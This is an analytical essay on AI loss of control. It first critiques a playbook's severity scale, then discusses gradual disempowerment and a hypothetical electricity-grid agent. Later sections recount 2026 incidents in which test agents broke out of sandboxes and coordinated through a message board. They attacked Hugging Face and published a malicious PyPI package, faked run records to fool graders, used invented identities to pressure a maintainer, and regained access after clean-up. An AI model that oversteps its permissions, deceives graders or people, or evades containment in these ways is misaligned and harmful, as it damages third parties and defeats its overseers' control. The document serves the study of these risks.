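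Measuring harm in dollars also distorts the scores. To estimate the cost of a security system paralysing US infrastructure, Stix and colleagues looked at Hurricane Maria, which did $90 billion of damage in Puerto Rico in 2017, or 87 per cent of the island's annual output. The same share of US output is $25.4 trillion, which they used as their upper bound. The formula gives Puerto Rico's actual loss a score of 74 and the hypothetical US loss a score of 91. Much of that gap is justified, because far more people live on the mainland. The rest arises because people there are richer, and wealth is not part of the playbook's definition of severity.

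### Disempowerment without extinction

People could permanently lose their say over the future while still alive, perhaps through a slow process with no disaster along the way. Of all the outcomes in the literature, this disempowerment is the one that a gradual loss of control most obviously leads to, but the playbook leaves it out. Stix and colleagues explain in a footnote that it is too uncertain for their method. The 130 works they reviewed include *Gradual Disempowerment*, the paper that named the idea, and an article by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh on existential risks that build up over time, but none of the 12 scenarios they graded came from either.

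Two of the strict scenarios began as accounts of disempowerment, one by the philosopher Leonard Dung and the other by Joe Carlsmith, who has written at length on power-seeking AI. Dung defines disempowerment as any condition in which humanity is permanently unable to determine its own future. He compares it to what people have done to chimpanzees, which are not extinct, but he thinks extinction is the most likely form it would take. Carlsmith calls extinction one salient route to disempowerment. Stix and colleagues graded both scenarios as extinction, so their graph includes disempowerment only in cases where everyone dies.

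A better estimate of the cost wouldn't solve this, because the written definition can include cases that the formula can't measure. If AI systems ran a growing economy, people lived comfortably, and nobody could change how any of it worked, the cost in lost output might be zero, which has no logarithm. Yet the playbook describes its upper boundary as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and by that description this world might well count as strict loss of control.

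The report anticipates much of this criticism. It calls the graph experimental, says that none of the boundaries is exact, and concedes that cost may not be the perfect proxy. It regards severity and persistence as "quasi-equivalent" only for the scenarios it plots. It suggests that researchers might instead score severity by how far each person's health or wellbeing had suffered. Its list of open questions includes scenarios in which severity and persistence diverge, and how to quantify disempowerment that stops short of extinction. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a web summary of the report, describes the three degrees as "approximate rather than numerically sharp" and says they are meant to give policymakers a vocabulary.

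That is a good reply to complaints about misprints and rough estimates. The three degrees work as vocabulary because they let an official call the Replit deletion a deviation, perhaps even one worth studying as an early warning, and take it seriously without declaring an emergency. The reply answers the complaint about the missing axis less well, because more precise cost estimates would still put every scenario on the diagonal.

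For gradual loss, it makes more sense to grade how recoverable control is, separately from the damage. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* does this by distinguishing extremely costly recovery from impossible recovery. It recommends that, if there are scenarios in which control would be impossible to regain, governments invest now in restricting what an AI system could attack. A world where people lived comfortably but could never regain control would get the gravest grade on this scheme, whatever its economic output. The scheme is hard to apply in practice, though, because people may find out that control is impossible to regain only after they have tried.

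## The stages, and the power that people hand over

An AI system can become very hard to remove through a series of ordinary decisions about where to use it and what to let it do. In the last chapter of Apollo's playbook, Stix and colleagues describe such a series in stages, from everyday use to the point where a single failure could cause loss of control.

### Apollo's sequence

The sequence begins when an organisation gives an AI system a job. The job and its setting are the deployment context. The organisation also gives the system affordances (resources or opportunities to affect the world, such as internet access) and permissions (authorisations to use an affordance in a given way, such as sending an email without approval). Stix and colleagues expect organisations to use AI in riskier settings and to widen its affordances and permissions, because capable systems are more useful when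 they can do more and companies and governments worry about falling behind their rivals.

If this continues, some system will have, or could get, enough capability and access to cause loss of control if something goes wrong. Stix and colleagues call this a state of vulnerability and compare it to sitting on a powder keg. It is hard to tell when this state begins because it depends partly on what the system could get. A company can list the passwords it has given a system, but not every password the system could obtain on its own.

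The trigger, or catalyst, can be either misalignment or a pure malfunction, where a system stops working as intended for some other reason. In a harmless example of a malfunction from Stix and colleagues, users asked an early GPT model what the string "SolidGoldMagikarp" referred to, and it explained the word "distribute", apparently because the string was too rare for the model ever to have used it. People usually learn of such faults only when they occur.

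Three things can happen in a state of vulnerability. A catalyst may never come, and the system runs safely until somebody retires it. A catalyst may cause loss of control at once. Or the conditions for loss of control may be in place before any harm occurs, which Stix and colleagues call suspended loss of control. For example, a system might be gathering resources, or safeguards might be containing a system that would otherwise do damage. People in this situation may not know that they are in it, or what is holding the harm back. It could look exactly like safety to them, so they could be confident that the label applied only afterwards.

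Systems can go through these stages out of order or skip some. According to Stix and colleagues, any change in a system's abilities, tendencies, use, affordances or permissions alters the risk, and society then faces the same branching again. A model update could end years of safe running, and an organisation could skip the early stages by putting a powerful new system straight into a control room. Stix and colleagues emphasise the danger, calling every deployment "a roll of the dice", but their reasoning also suggests that an organisation may leave the state of vulnerability altogether if it takes access away from a system. It is a separate question whether those who stay in that state must eventually lose control.

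Two routes lead to a state of vulnerability. In the AI-led route, a system gets around its limits and takes access that nobody meant it to have. In the human-led route, people give the system access because they misjudge it, accept more risk in return for more usefulness, or feel they must keep up with competitors.

### From purchase orders to power supply

Suppose a company runs a country's electricity grid. Supply has to match demand at every moment, so each day a team of twelve schedulers decides which power stations will run the next day, and when. In the first year, the company buys an AI agent to draft purchase orders for spare parts.

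| Year | What the agent does | Who authorised it | What withdrawal would cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Drafts purchase orders, which a buyer checks and signs | The head of purchasing | Almost nothing, as buyers write their own orders again |
| 2 | Sends orders under $50,000 without a signature | The finance director | Two new buyers and a few weeks of delays |
| 4 | Buys reserve power, by paying power stations to stand by | The operations director | Several months of dearer reserves |
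| 6 | Drafts the next day's supply schedule, which the schedulers check | The board | Overtime for the schedulers and slightly higher bills |
| 8 | Sends the schedule straight to power stations, though staff can override it | The board, with the regulator's consent | Up to a year of hiring and retraining |
| 10 | Schedules a far more complicated grid, with no human scheduler left | The regulator approved the new market rules, but nobody approved doing without schedulers | Repeated blackouts if done at once, or about two years of retraining and rule changes |

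In the first two years the company gives up very little control. If the agent orders the wrong transformer, a buyer can cancel the order. Letting the agent buy reserve power is a bigger step than it looks, because to do it well the agent needs demand forecasts and a list of power stations closed for repair. It then has most of the information a scheduler uses, so letting it draft the schedule seems a small extension of its job.

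The grid also changes to suit the agent. With sixty power stations and a schedule in half-hour steps, the company has to make 2,880 settings a day, which twelve people with ordinary software can manage. The agent can handle many more, so the regulator lets 40,000 batteries and small generators into the market and shortens the steps to five minutes. Including the sixty power stations, the total is now about 11.54 million settings a day. By the time the last scheduler retires, rehiring the whole team wouldn't be enough, because they knew how to run the old grid and it has since been replaced.

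The company probably enters a state of vulnerability at some point between years eight and ten. Stix and colleagues' $1.4 billion threshold for bounded loss of control equals 140,000 megawatt-hours of lost electricity at the low price they used, $10,000 per megawatt-hour. If the grid supplies 20,000 megawatts on average, a total blackout would reach that threshold in seven hours. The schedulers could probably take over in time in year eight, but nobody could by year ten. Nobody could tell from the company's meeting minutes when this changed, because the last step was a manager's decision not to fill a vacancy.

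A malfunction alone could then cause actual loss of control. Suppose a software update changes the code that marks a power station as closed for repair, and the agent reads the new code as "available". It then schedules electricity that doesn't exist. In year six, a scheduler who knew the power stations would probably have noticed. In year ten, the power goes out, and the people who could have drawn up an emergency schedule have retired.

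Misalignment could lead to suspended loss of control. If the developers rewarded the agent for cheap schedules that avoided shortages, and trained it on data from mild winters, it might learn to keep too little power in reserve. For three winters there are no shortages. Bills fall, and managers give the agent more to do because of the savings. On a cold, windless evening in the fourth winter, there isn't enough electricity. Until that evening, the company's results would look just like those of a company with a safe agent.

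Each change reopens the question of whether the grid is safe. A new version of the agent might keep larger reserves or have a new fault, and ten good years with the old version would be only weak evidence about the new one. The company could also reduce its dependence on the agent by keeping six schedulers, having them run the grid by hand one day a month, and agreeing with the regulator on simple emergency rules that use only the sixty large power stations. A failure of the agent would then be expensive but manageable.

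By year ten the agent is a borderline case of lasting unauthorised power. It decides which power stations run, and removing it would cause enormous losses. Authorised people approved each new task, but nobody approved making the country unable to run its grid without the agent.

### Why people keep handing over power

Competition is the usual explanation for why people hand power to AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on AI and national security, describes an "erosion of control" in which companies that refuse to let AI guide their decisions lose out to those that allow it. AI systems start by writing emails and go on to manage projects, departments and whole supply chains. Once they set the pace, a company needs more AI to keep up. Armies are under the same pressure, because an army without AI would be outmatched. Authority can pass to AI without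 anyone intending it, through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions".

The argument about rivals applies less to the grid company, since a grid operator normally has no rival in its own territory. The pressure there would come from customers who want lower bills and from electricity traders whose AI agents change their bids faster than a person can respond, so the argument about pace still applies.

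Costs also favour replacing people with AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that a human expert takes years to train and can't be copied, while another copy of an AI system requires only more computing power. Employers who hire people also have to pay payroll taxes and follow rules on wages and safety, and few such rules apply to AI.

People may lose the skills for a job before AI can do it, which Kulveit and colleagues call anticipatory disinvestment. If, in year five, students expect AI to take over scheduling, few will train as schedulers. The company will then find it hard to fill vacancies, which gives it another reason to rely on the agent.

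Not every lost skill matters. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) don't regard people as disempowered if they rely on satellite navigation and can no longer navigate by the stars. Similarly, the grid company can safely forget how to write purchase orders by hand, but not how to schedule power, because nobody else in the country knows how to do it.

Trust is harder to study. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom worked at Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude. They looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, or in which users handed over moral judgements or personal decisions. Even the most common kind of severe case occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Some users repeatedly asked what to write to a romantic partner and appeared to send the chatbot's text word for word. A few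 later regretted sending such messages, and one said "it wasn't me".

The researchers also examined conversations that users had chosen to rate between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe cases became more common over that period, especially after May 2025. The increase may only reflect a change in who submitted ratings, and the study measured the potential for harm more than harm itself. Users gave the moderate and severe cases a thumbs-up more often than average. If managers are like chatbot users in this respect, their satisfaction with an AI agent is weak evidence of whether they have delegated too much to it. That comparison is very uncertain, since asking for help with a love letter is very different from running a control room.

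All of this makes AI systems harder to switch off. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a society's future dependence on AI to its present dependence on power grids, which nobody can shut down without immense disruption. Part of the difficulty comes from what people have built around a technology. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, notes that technologies often become locked in more because of sunk costs, routines and the need to coordinate than because they are better. The US had more than twenty incompatible railway gauges before the Civil War, and the Union's victory helped to make one of them the standard. Changing it later would have meant replacing track and trains across the country, however good the new gauge was. The grid company's 40,000 batteries and its five-minute market create the same kind of lock-in.

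### The economy, culture and the state

If one grid company becomes dependent on an AI agent, a regulator or government can still step in. Kulveit and colleagues consider what would happen if most organisations, including governments, became dependent at the same time. They give two reasons why economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well today. People steer these institutions deliberately, by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy. The institutions also need people. A company needs workers and customers, an ideology needs followers, and an army needs soldiers who will obey. People can easily overlook how much this need protects them, because nobody has ever lived in a society without it.

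In the US, payments for labour have made up around 60 per cent of the economy for more than a century, and consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending. Most people can buy things because somebody pays them to work. If AI systems did the work, that pay would go elsewhere unless governments redistributed it, and businesses would have less reason to produce what people want. The early signs could be misleading, because in a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first as automation spreads, then collapse before automation is complete.

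Culture has had a similar safeguard. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, which limited the harm it could do. AI systems that created and spread ideas among themselves could keep such an ideology going without any human followers. Human culture might still flourish but have little influence, and Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the situation of many Indigenous cultures in North America today.

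Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues point to states funded largely by oil revenue, whose rulers have less need to listen to their citizens. A government funded by taxes on AI companies that used AI to police its streets could be in a similar position. Oil states are probably the closest test of this theory, and the evidence from them is mixed. Norway earns a lot from oil and is a stable democracy, though it was a democracy before it found the oil and still relies on its citizens' work and taxes.

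Governments could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would solve the economic problem but create a political one, because citizens would depend on the state for their living while the state no longer depended on them. More generally, they expect losses in one area to spread to the others. For example, a company that has grown rich by replacing workers can use its money to influence laws and public opinion.

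Disempowerment can be relative, in which case people may be richer than today but decide very little, or absolute, in which case they struggle to get necessities. The first could turn into the second if, for example, businesses run by AI systems could pay more for electricity than households. A scheduling agent told to sell to the highest bidder would then send the electricity to those businesses, and it would be doing exactly what its owner had asked.

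This case doesn't fit Apollo's sequence, because nothing has malfunctioned. Stix and colleagues consider loss of control implausible without a malfunction, whereas Kulveit and colleagues believe that people could permanently lose their influence while every AI system follows its instructions. The disagreement matters because an agency that looked only for faults in AI systems would miss gradual disempowerment.

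### Many small harms and one trigger

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes an accumulative catastrophe, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Kasirzadeh contrasts this with the decisive catastrophe that people usually fear, an abrupt event such as a takeover by a superintelligent system.

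Her scenario is set in 2040. Fake images and targeted propaganda have made public debate almost impossible, criminals hack networks of household devices, surveillance is everywhere, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Financial markets collapse, distrust prevents governments from responding together, and regional conflicts grow into wars. A healthier society might have survived the same attack, because people get through a two-day blackout much more easily if they believe official instructions about water and hospitals.

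This account is closer to Apollo's sequence than gradual disempowerment is, because a trigger follows a period of growing weakness. But the weakness is in society as a whole, not in one organisation's arrangements with one system. No AI system has to hold lasting power before or after the attack.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out or losing its chance to recover. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can spread worldwide, but not that the world couldn't recover from one. Another objection is that so many interacting harms would be impossible to predict. She treats the complexity as a strength, because it shows where monitoring is needed. This reply would be more convincing if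 she had proposed thresholds at which small harms become dangerous together. She leaves these to later work, so it is hard to tell what evidence would count against the theory.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) cites the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, a small precedent for a technology that spread slowly and failed suddenly. Financial firms had taken years to move to high-speed automated trading. That day, one large sell order set off a wave of selling by algorithms, and US share indices lost almost $1 trillion in value and then rebounded, all in under half an hour. The quick recovery makes the crash a weak precedent for permanent loss of control. But it does show that people may keep a technology after it fails badly, since regulators introduced automatic pauses in trading and left the algorithms in place.

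### Resistance, votes and the way back

People might also refuse to go along with this. Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that Kasirzadeh describes only feedback that makes matters worse and treats people as onlookers, as do Kulveit and colleagues. People have often organised to resist new technology. English textile workers, the Luddites, smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike partly to demand rules on the use of AI. Jedlička expects more such resistance, because AI threatens skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier displaced workers.

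The complaint about feedback is overstated. Kulveit and colleagues discuss checks and balances at length and explain why they think these could fail, and Kasirzadeh's diagram of accumulating risk allows for temporary recoveries. Jedlička is right, though, that both accounts contain little about organised resistance. Kulveit and colleagues mostly suggest that a government with advanced AI could predict protests and shut them down.

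Whether resistance works may depend on when it happens. Jedlička concedes that the direct impact of the machine-breakers was often short-lived. The screenwriters had more leverage because the studios still needed scripts. At the grid company, the schedulers could have won a great deal by striking in year six, when the agent couldn't run the grid without them, but by year ten none are left to strike. Resistance is therefore strongest while organisations still depend on people, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that dependence to disappear. Jedlička's criticism doesn't refute their theory, but it limits the theory to cases where people act too late.

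Jedlička also doubts that the process would be the same everywhere. The EU has strict AI laws and a tradition of protecting workers, China's government keeps tight control of its economy, and the US has relied more on voluntary measures. Some countries might therefore keep human control much longer than others, which makes a global and permanent loss less likely. But Kulveit and colleagues warn that if cautious countries gave up the economic benefits of AI, the most powerful economies might be those where people had the least influence.

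*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, gives the simpler reply that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. That reply is strong as long as governments can carry out what voters choose. But if officials relied on AI systems to write, explain and enforce the laws, elections could continue with little effect on what governments do.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* suggests that delegation alone isn't disempowerment, because people constantly delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the goals, the rules and who is in charge. Disempowerment is permanent only if there is also no realistic way to restore people's influence. The grid company in year ten hasn't reached that point. A newly elected government could order it to train schedulers and simplify the market, although the agent would have to keep running the grid for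 the two years this would take.

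## Power that systems take for themselves: the incidents and tests of 2025 and 2026

People gave the grid company's agent all its access, but in the AI-led route, a system takes access for itself. AI agents did this repeatedly in 2026, mostly while their developers or a government institute were testing how well the agents could hack.

In October 2026 the AI safety researcher Oly Sourbut distinguished four things an agent might do. It might break into somebody else's system, or break out of a sandbox, a test environment meant to contain its actions. It might also escape fully and keep running where its developer can't reach it, or infiltrate an organisation by abusing a position that people there have given it. Sourbut holds that only break-ins and break-outs have happened so far. After either of these, the agent usually still runs on its developer's computers, so the developer can end it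 by stopping the run, which would no longer work after a full escape.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents a hacking test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to use a particular software weakness to get a secret string of text, known as a flag. The agents had no direct access to the internet and no approved way to contact one another. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published the most detailed outside account of what followed, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff spent six days at OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They estimate that about 95 per cent of the agents involved used an unreleased research model. The rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with some of its safeguards against hacking switched off.

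Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another came from those 198. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. They could all install software from the same internal store, and some found that they could leave each other notes there. In five days, about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others gave up their chance of passing to gather information for the group.

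Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flags. But they expected an automated grader to read the record of each run and fail any agent that had got its flag the wrong way. OpenAI hadn't set up such a check, so the agents could have cheated just by handing in the flags. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. METR concludes that they mainly wanted to find out how the grader worked, while OpenAI puts more weight on a search for solutions to steal. Many agents had already concluded that their tasks had no solution, which fits better with METR's explanation.

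The agents got in with login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet, and then exploited flaws in the platform. In under 13 hours they went from running commands in one place to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. They ran code on 41 of the production workers that handle users' datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July.

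The break-in lasted about three days, but agents had been getting around OpenAI's restrictions since May.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May | Left notes in the software store and used a flaw in it to reach the internet | An internal team noticed some of this around 26 May |
| 26 June to 4 July | Took administrator control of the store, created a permanent account and overloaded the store until it crashed | After an alert on 27 June, on-call staff advised that the test could continue |
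| 5 to 7 July | Lost this access | Took the store offline, revoked credentials, blocked the known flaws and resumed testing |
| 8 to 13 July | Built a new message board, broke into Hugging Face and obtained a key for administering the store | Did not detect the attack |
| 19 July | Found left-over key material, regained administrator control and spread into OpenAI's research cloud | Received an alert and began to investigate |
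| 20 July | Lost the access that OpenAI knew of | Removed 22 administrator accounts, disabled 311 message-board repositories and began rebuilding the affected systems |

OpenAI's staff had seen parts of the activity three times before mid-July, but the people in charge of incident response didn't grasp what the messages between agents meant. This contradicts the claim in *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it* (Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury, 2026) that OpenAI did not detect the activity until mid-July. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted the platform as a customer to ask whether the attackers had reached OpenAI's data. It connected the attack with its own agents only on 20 July, when it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere.

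The clean-up in early July ended the agents' existing access. But a day after testing resumed they had a new message board, and within a week they had used a different flaw to get an administrator's key. Training may partly explain why they regained access. The research model had gone through training while the earlier message board was in use, and OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing systems they weren't supposed to touch.

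The agents that regained control on 19 July ran on a different model and were taking a separate test. They found key material and code that earlier agents had left in a part of the store that anyone could read, so the access outlasted the runs of the agents that first obtained it. OpenAI's second response went much further than its first, and by 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model.

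This incident also came closer to infiltration from inside than any of the year's other main incidents. Some agents had replaced a trusted software package in the store with their own version, which other OpenAI jobs could have loaded and run. OpenAI found no evidence that any of those jobs did. Sourbut's judgement that infiltration hasn't happened is reasonable if infiltration requires a position the organisation relies on. These agents were test subjects, and OpenAI could stop their tests without losing anything it needed.

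The two accounts are harder to reconcile on tampering. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 run records that METR studied contained faked results, in which an agent appeared to run one command but actually ran another. These fakes were small, obvious trials aimed at fooling the automated grader, not people. Yet OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. METR's investigators also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, to read most of the records, and they acknowledge that they might not have noticed if it had misled them.

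### Anthropic's four cases

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own hacking tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported three cases in which a Claude model got into other organisations' systems. A fourth case, from January, came to light in August. The company then widened the search to 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

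In all four cases the model had to find a flag on a fictional company's computers. It was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The runs involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of work. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to the fictional one's, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task. An unreleased research model broke into unrelated accounts and stopped when it identified them as real, but when Anthropic replayed that moment, the model usually carried on.

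The company is most worried about Claude Mythos 5. The model decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software comes, and wait for its fictional target to install it. The run took 1,881 actions, most of them attempts to get the package published. The model needed an email address to register an account, and it looked for a phone number so that it could get the address. It tried to use other people's payment credentials and searched for cryptocurrency to pay for the number. It got no money, but eventually found a free email service that PyPI accepted. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, all of them probably belonging to security companies that check new software. One system leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter that company's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour, and the session timed out while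 the model was preparing another.

Anthropic first said that the models made these attacks because they took the internet for part of the simulation, but it withdrew that explanation in September. Researchers had shown separate copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the run, one piece at a time, and the copies judged 79 per cent of it to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly recognised such signs in only about 1 per cent of its actions. When the researchers added stronger hints that the internet was real, the model more often wrote that it might be, but it didn't attack less. Telling the model outright that the server was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route, but in 22 per cent of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

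Anthropic calls these faults biased reasoning and recklessness. It found no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the assigned task. In another, more worrying Anthropic experiment, a reminder to stay within the task stopped Mythos 5 immediately in 90 per cent of replays if it came just before the next action, but in only 40 per cent if it came three turns earlier. An operator who states the limits only once, at the start of a 30-hour run, may have little control over the agent by the end.

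### The UK AI Security Institute's test

Staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, deliberately gave the agents internet access. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff ran a hacking challenge on a simulated network 122 times with seven models. Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of the runs took a total of 19 unapproved actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) puts the number of affected Mythos 5 runs at nine out of 43, or about one in five.

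In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code. Anthropic found no such concealment in its own four cases, so the same model may hide its actions in one setting and leave them visible in another.

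AISI's security staff noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They stopped every run within an hour of the alert. The institute found no resulting harm, and worked with GitHub, which hosted the project, to remove what the agents had left there. The alert came from general security monitoring, because nobody had set up monitoring for the test itself.

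Badly written instructions made some runs harder by leading agents to believe that no legitimate solution existed. This explains only part of the agents' behaviour, since they also targeted real people in runs where they had everything they needed. One agent posted public messages with instructions for reusing accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them.

A Google model also broke into three companies, as Willison (2026) noted on his blog. Torreggiani and colleagues list a similar disclosure by Meta, an OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian government health portal in June, and more than 16,000 visits by OpenAI agents to a United Nations data site that had tried to filter them out. By May, METR had already counted 44 cases of agents knowingly overstepping their instructions, according to 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice on global problems.

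### How often it happens in tests

An incident shows that a model can do something, but it is poor evidence of how often the model would do it. Anthropic estimated this using simulations based on the summer's incidents. In a simulation of the PyPI case, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. Two later models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, behaved similarly about 30 per cent of the time.

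The two later models took harmful actions only after stating that their environment was simulated. They were correct, so Anthropic is cautious about how far the results apply to the real world.

A rate of 30 per cent is a clear improvement on 80, but companies now run very large numbers of agents. In 10,000 runs under the same conditions, about 3,000 would still involve this behaviour. Ordinary work rarely includes instructions to hack anyone, so the rate in practice should be much lower. But the Hugging Face attack grew out of a message board that a single agent had started, and agents that would never start such an attack might still join one.

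XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree over whether newer models do better because of better training or because they are aware of being tested. If the cause is awareness, the figures could be a poor guide to how the models behave in real use.

Older laboratory evidence is weaker still. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* covers 19 studies of models available up to mid-2025. Three reviewers judged whether each study measured what it was meant to measure, covered the whole ability, and would apply outside the laboratory. They looked at eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, such as deception and self-preservation, and rated the overall case "weakly plausible", meaning that the evidence leans towards a risk but has serious flaws,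 not that the risk is small.

The review found the broadest support for deception. It found only two studies of autonomous replication, in which a system copies itself and keeps the copies running, and their results conflicted. It also found that reward hacking, or cheating to get a better score, had not yet appeared under natural conditions. The Hugging Face attack has largely filled that gap, because nobody had prompted the agents to cheat and they attacked real systems. It is much weaker evidence on whether models can replicate, because the agents were still running on OpenAI's computers. Even after a year of break-ins, the evidence for a full escape therefore remains thin.

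Tests can also miss dangerous behaviour. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misalignment as severe as that of Mythos 5. It has since tried several kinds of monitor on its incidents. New monitors that block actions in real time caught the behaviour reliably. But monitors that read a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the PyPI case, because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated.

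The damage so far may have stayed small partly because the models weren't capable of doing more. If so, the risk of greater damage will grow with each release of a more capable model, unless safeguards improve at least as fast.

### Alignment or security

Some people see the incidents mainly as failures of alignment. Ajeya Cotra, who took part in METR's investigation, called the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot" on her blog Planned Obsolescence and said it might be the last one people get. Häggström, in *Going rogue*, considers it the clearest warning so far that AI is nearing a catastrophically dangerous level. METR's findings are the best evidence for this view. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent joined in. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their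 task, but went ahead because they thought it would help the other agents.

Others see these incidents as basic security failures. McKerchar, in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos, says the OpenAI case is more about containment than about an attacker, and thinks that precautions known for three decades still decide the outcome. Goncalves De Oliviera, in *What do the latest “rogue AI” security incidents mean for businesses?*, is also sceptical of talk about models going rogue. Plenty of evidence supports this view. OpenAI gave many agents the same login, and its staff let a test continue after an alert. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software used in its public products could cut the model's tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Anthropic also believes its four cases wouldn't have happened if the test environments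 had been properly isolated.

In *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport points out that models sometimes produce plausible reasoning that has little to do with how they reached an answer. That is a good reason to doubt motives inferred from an agent's written reasoning, including METR's account of why the agents joined in. It doesn't cast doubt on the attack itself, which Hugging Face detected in its own systems. Anthropic's replays are also less open to the objection, because they tested whether the model's actions changed when the evidence did.

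The security explanation works least well for the AISI case, where the internet access was intentional and no agent broke out of the sandbox. AISI could have restricted the connection more tightly, and now plans to. But an employer often can't do that, because an agent that handles a company's email must be able to write to strangers. The employer then depends much more on the agent not wanting to deceive people.

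In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) agree with security specialists that the incidents were primarily a security failure and that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. They also agree with safety researchers that new laws and technical work are urgent, because nobody yet knows how to contain much more capable agents. They would put extra money into control before alignment, where control means methods that limit what an agent can do even if it is misaligned. They also want companies to be liable for what their agents do.

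Kapoor and Narayanan argue that the year's events support their expectation of gradual change. Agents misbehaved, and the public found out, while the agents were still far from doing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done. They concede that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. Their main disagreement with Cotra is over whether the next warning will be as visible, which Cotra doubts. The evidence partly supports both views. The agents' attempts to fake their records were crude, but OpenAI took more than two months to understand what its agents were doing, and it connected them with the attack only after the victim had gone public.

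On balance, Kapoor and Narayanan have the better case about the incidents of July 2026, but their case is weaker for future ones. Better containment would probably have stopped most of the July incidents, regardless of any flaws in the models. It would do much less about agents that need broad access for their work.

### How much lasting power the agents gained

None of the main incidents meets all three conditions for lasting unauthorised power.

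| Incident | Could the agents determine what happened? | Did their power survive removal? | Had anyone entitled granted it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's agents | Yes, in parts of Hugging Face and OpenAI's research systems | No, though they regained access after the first clean-up | No |
| Anthropic's four cases | Yes, briefly, in several outside systems | No, as far as anyone knows | No |
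| AISI's test | Very little, because the maintainer refused | No, though later agents reused some accounts | Internet access, but not deceiving or attacking anyone |

All of them involved power that nobody had authorised, and most involved real power for a few hours or days, but it did not last in any of them. The Institute for Security and Technology placed three of the incidents at Level 2 on its warning scale.

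OpenAI's agents came closest. Removing their access in early July caused the company little disruption, but it had to do so twice, and the second time it shut down a whole family of models. OpenAI could do this because nobody depended on them. If the same model had been scheduling a country's electricity, deciding to stop it would have been far harder.

The left-over keys at OpenAI and the reused accounts at AISI suggest that power could outlast any single agent. In both cases, an agent benefited from access that another had obtained, so stopping the agent that first obtained it wasn't enough. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison, warns that agents that can leave each other instructions in email or shared documents would have what a computer worm needs to spread. Worms are hard to remove because an unchecked machine can reinfect a cleaned one.

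## Does vulnerability end in loss of control?

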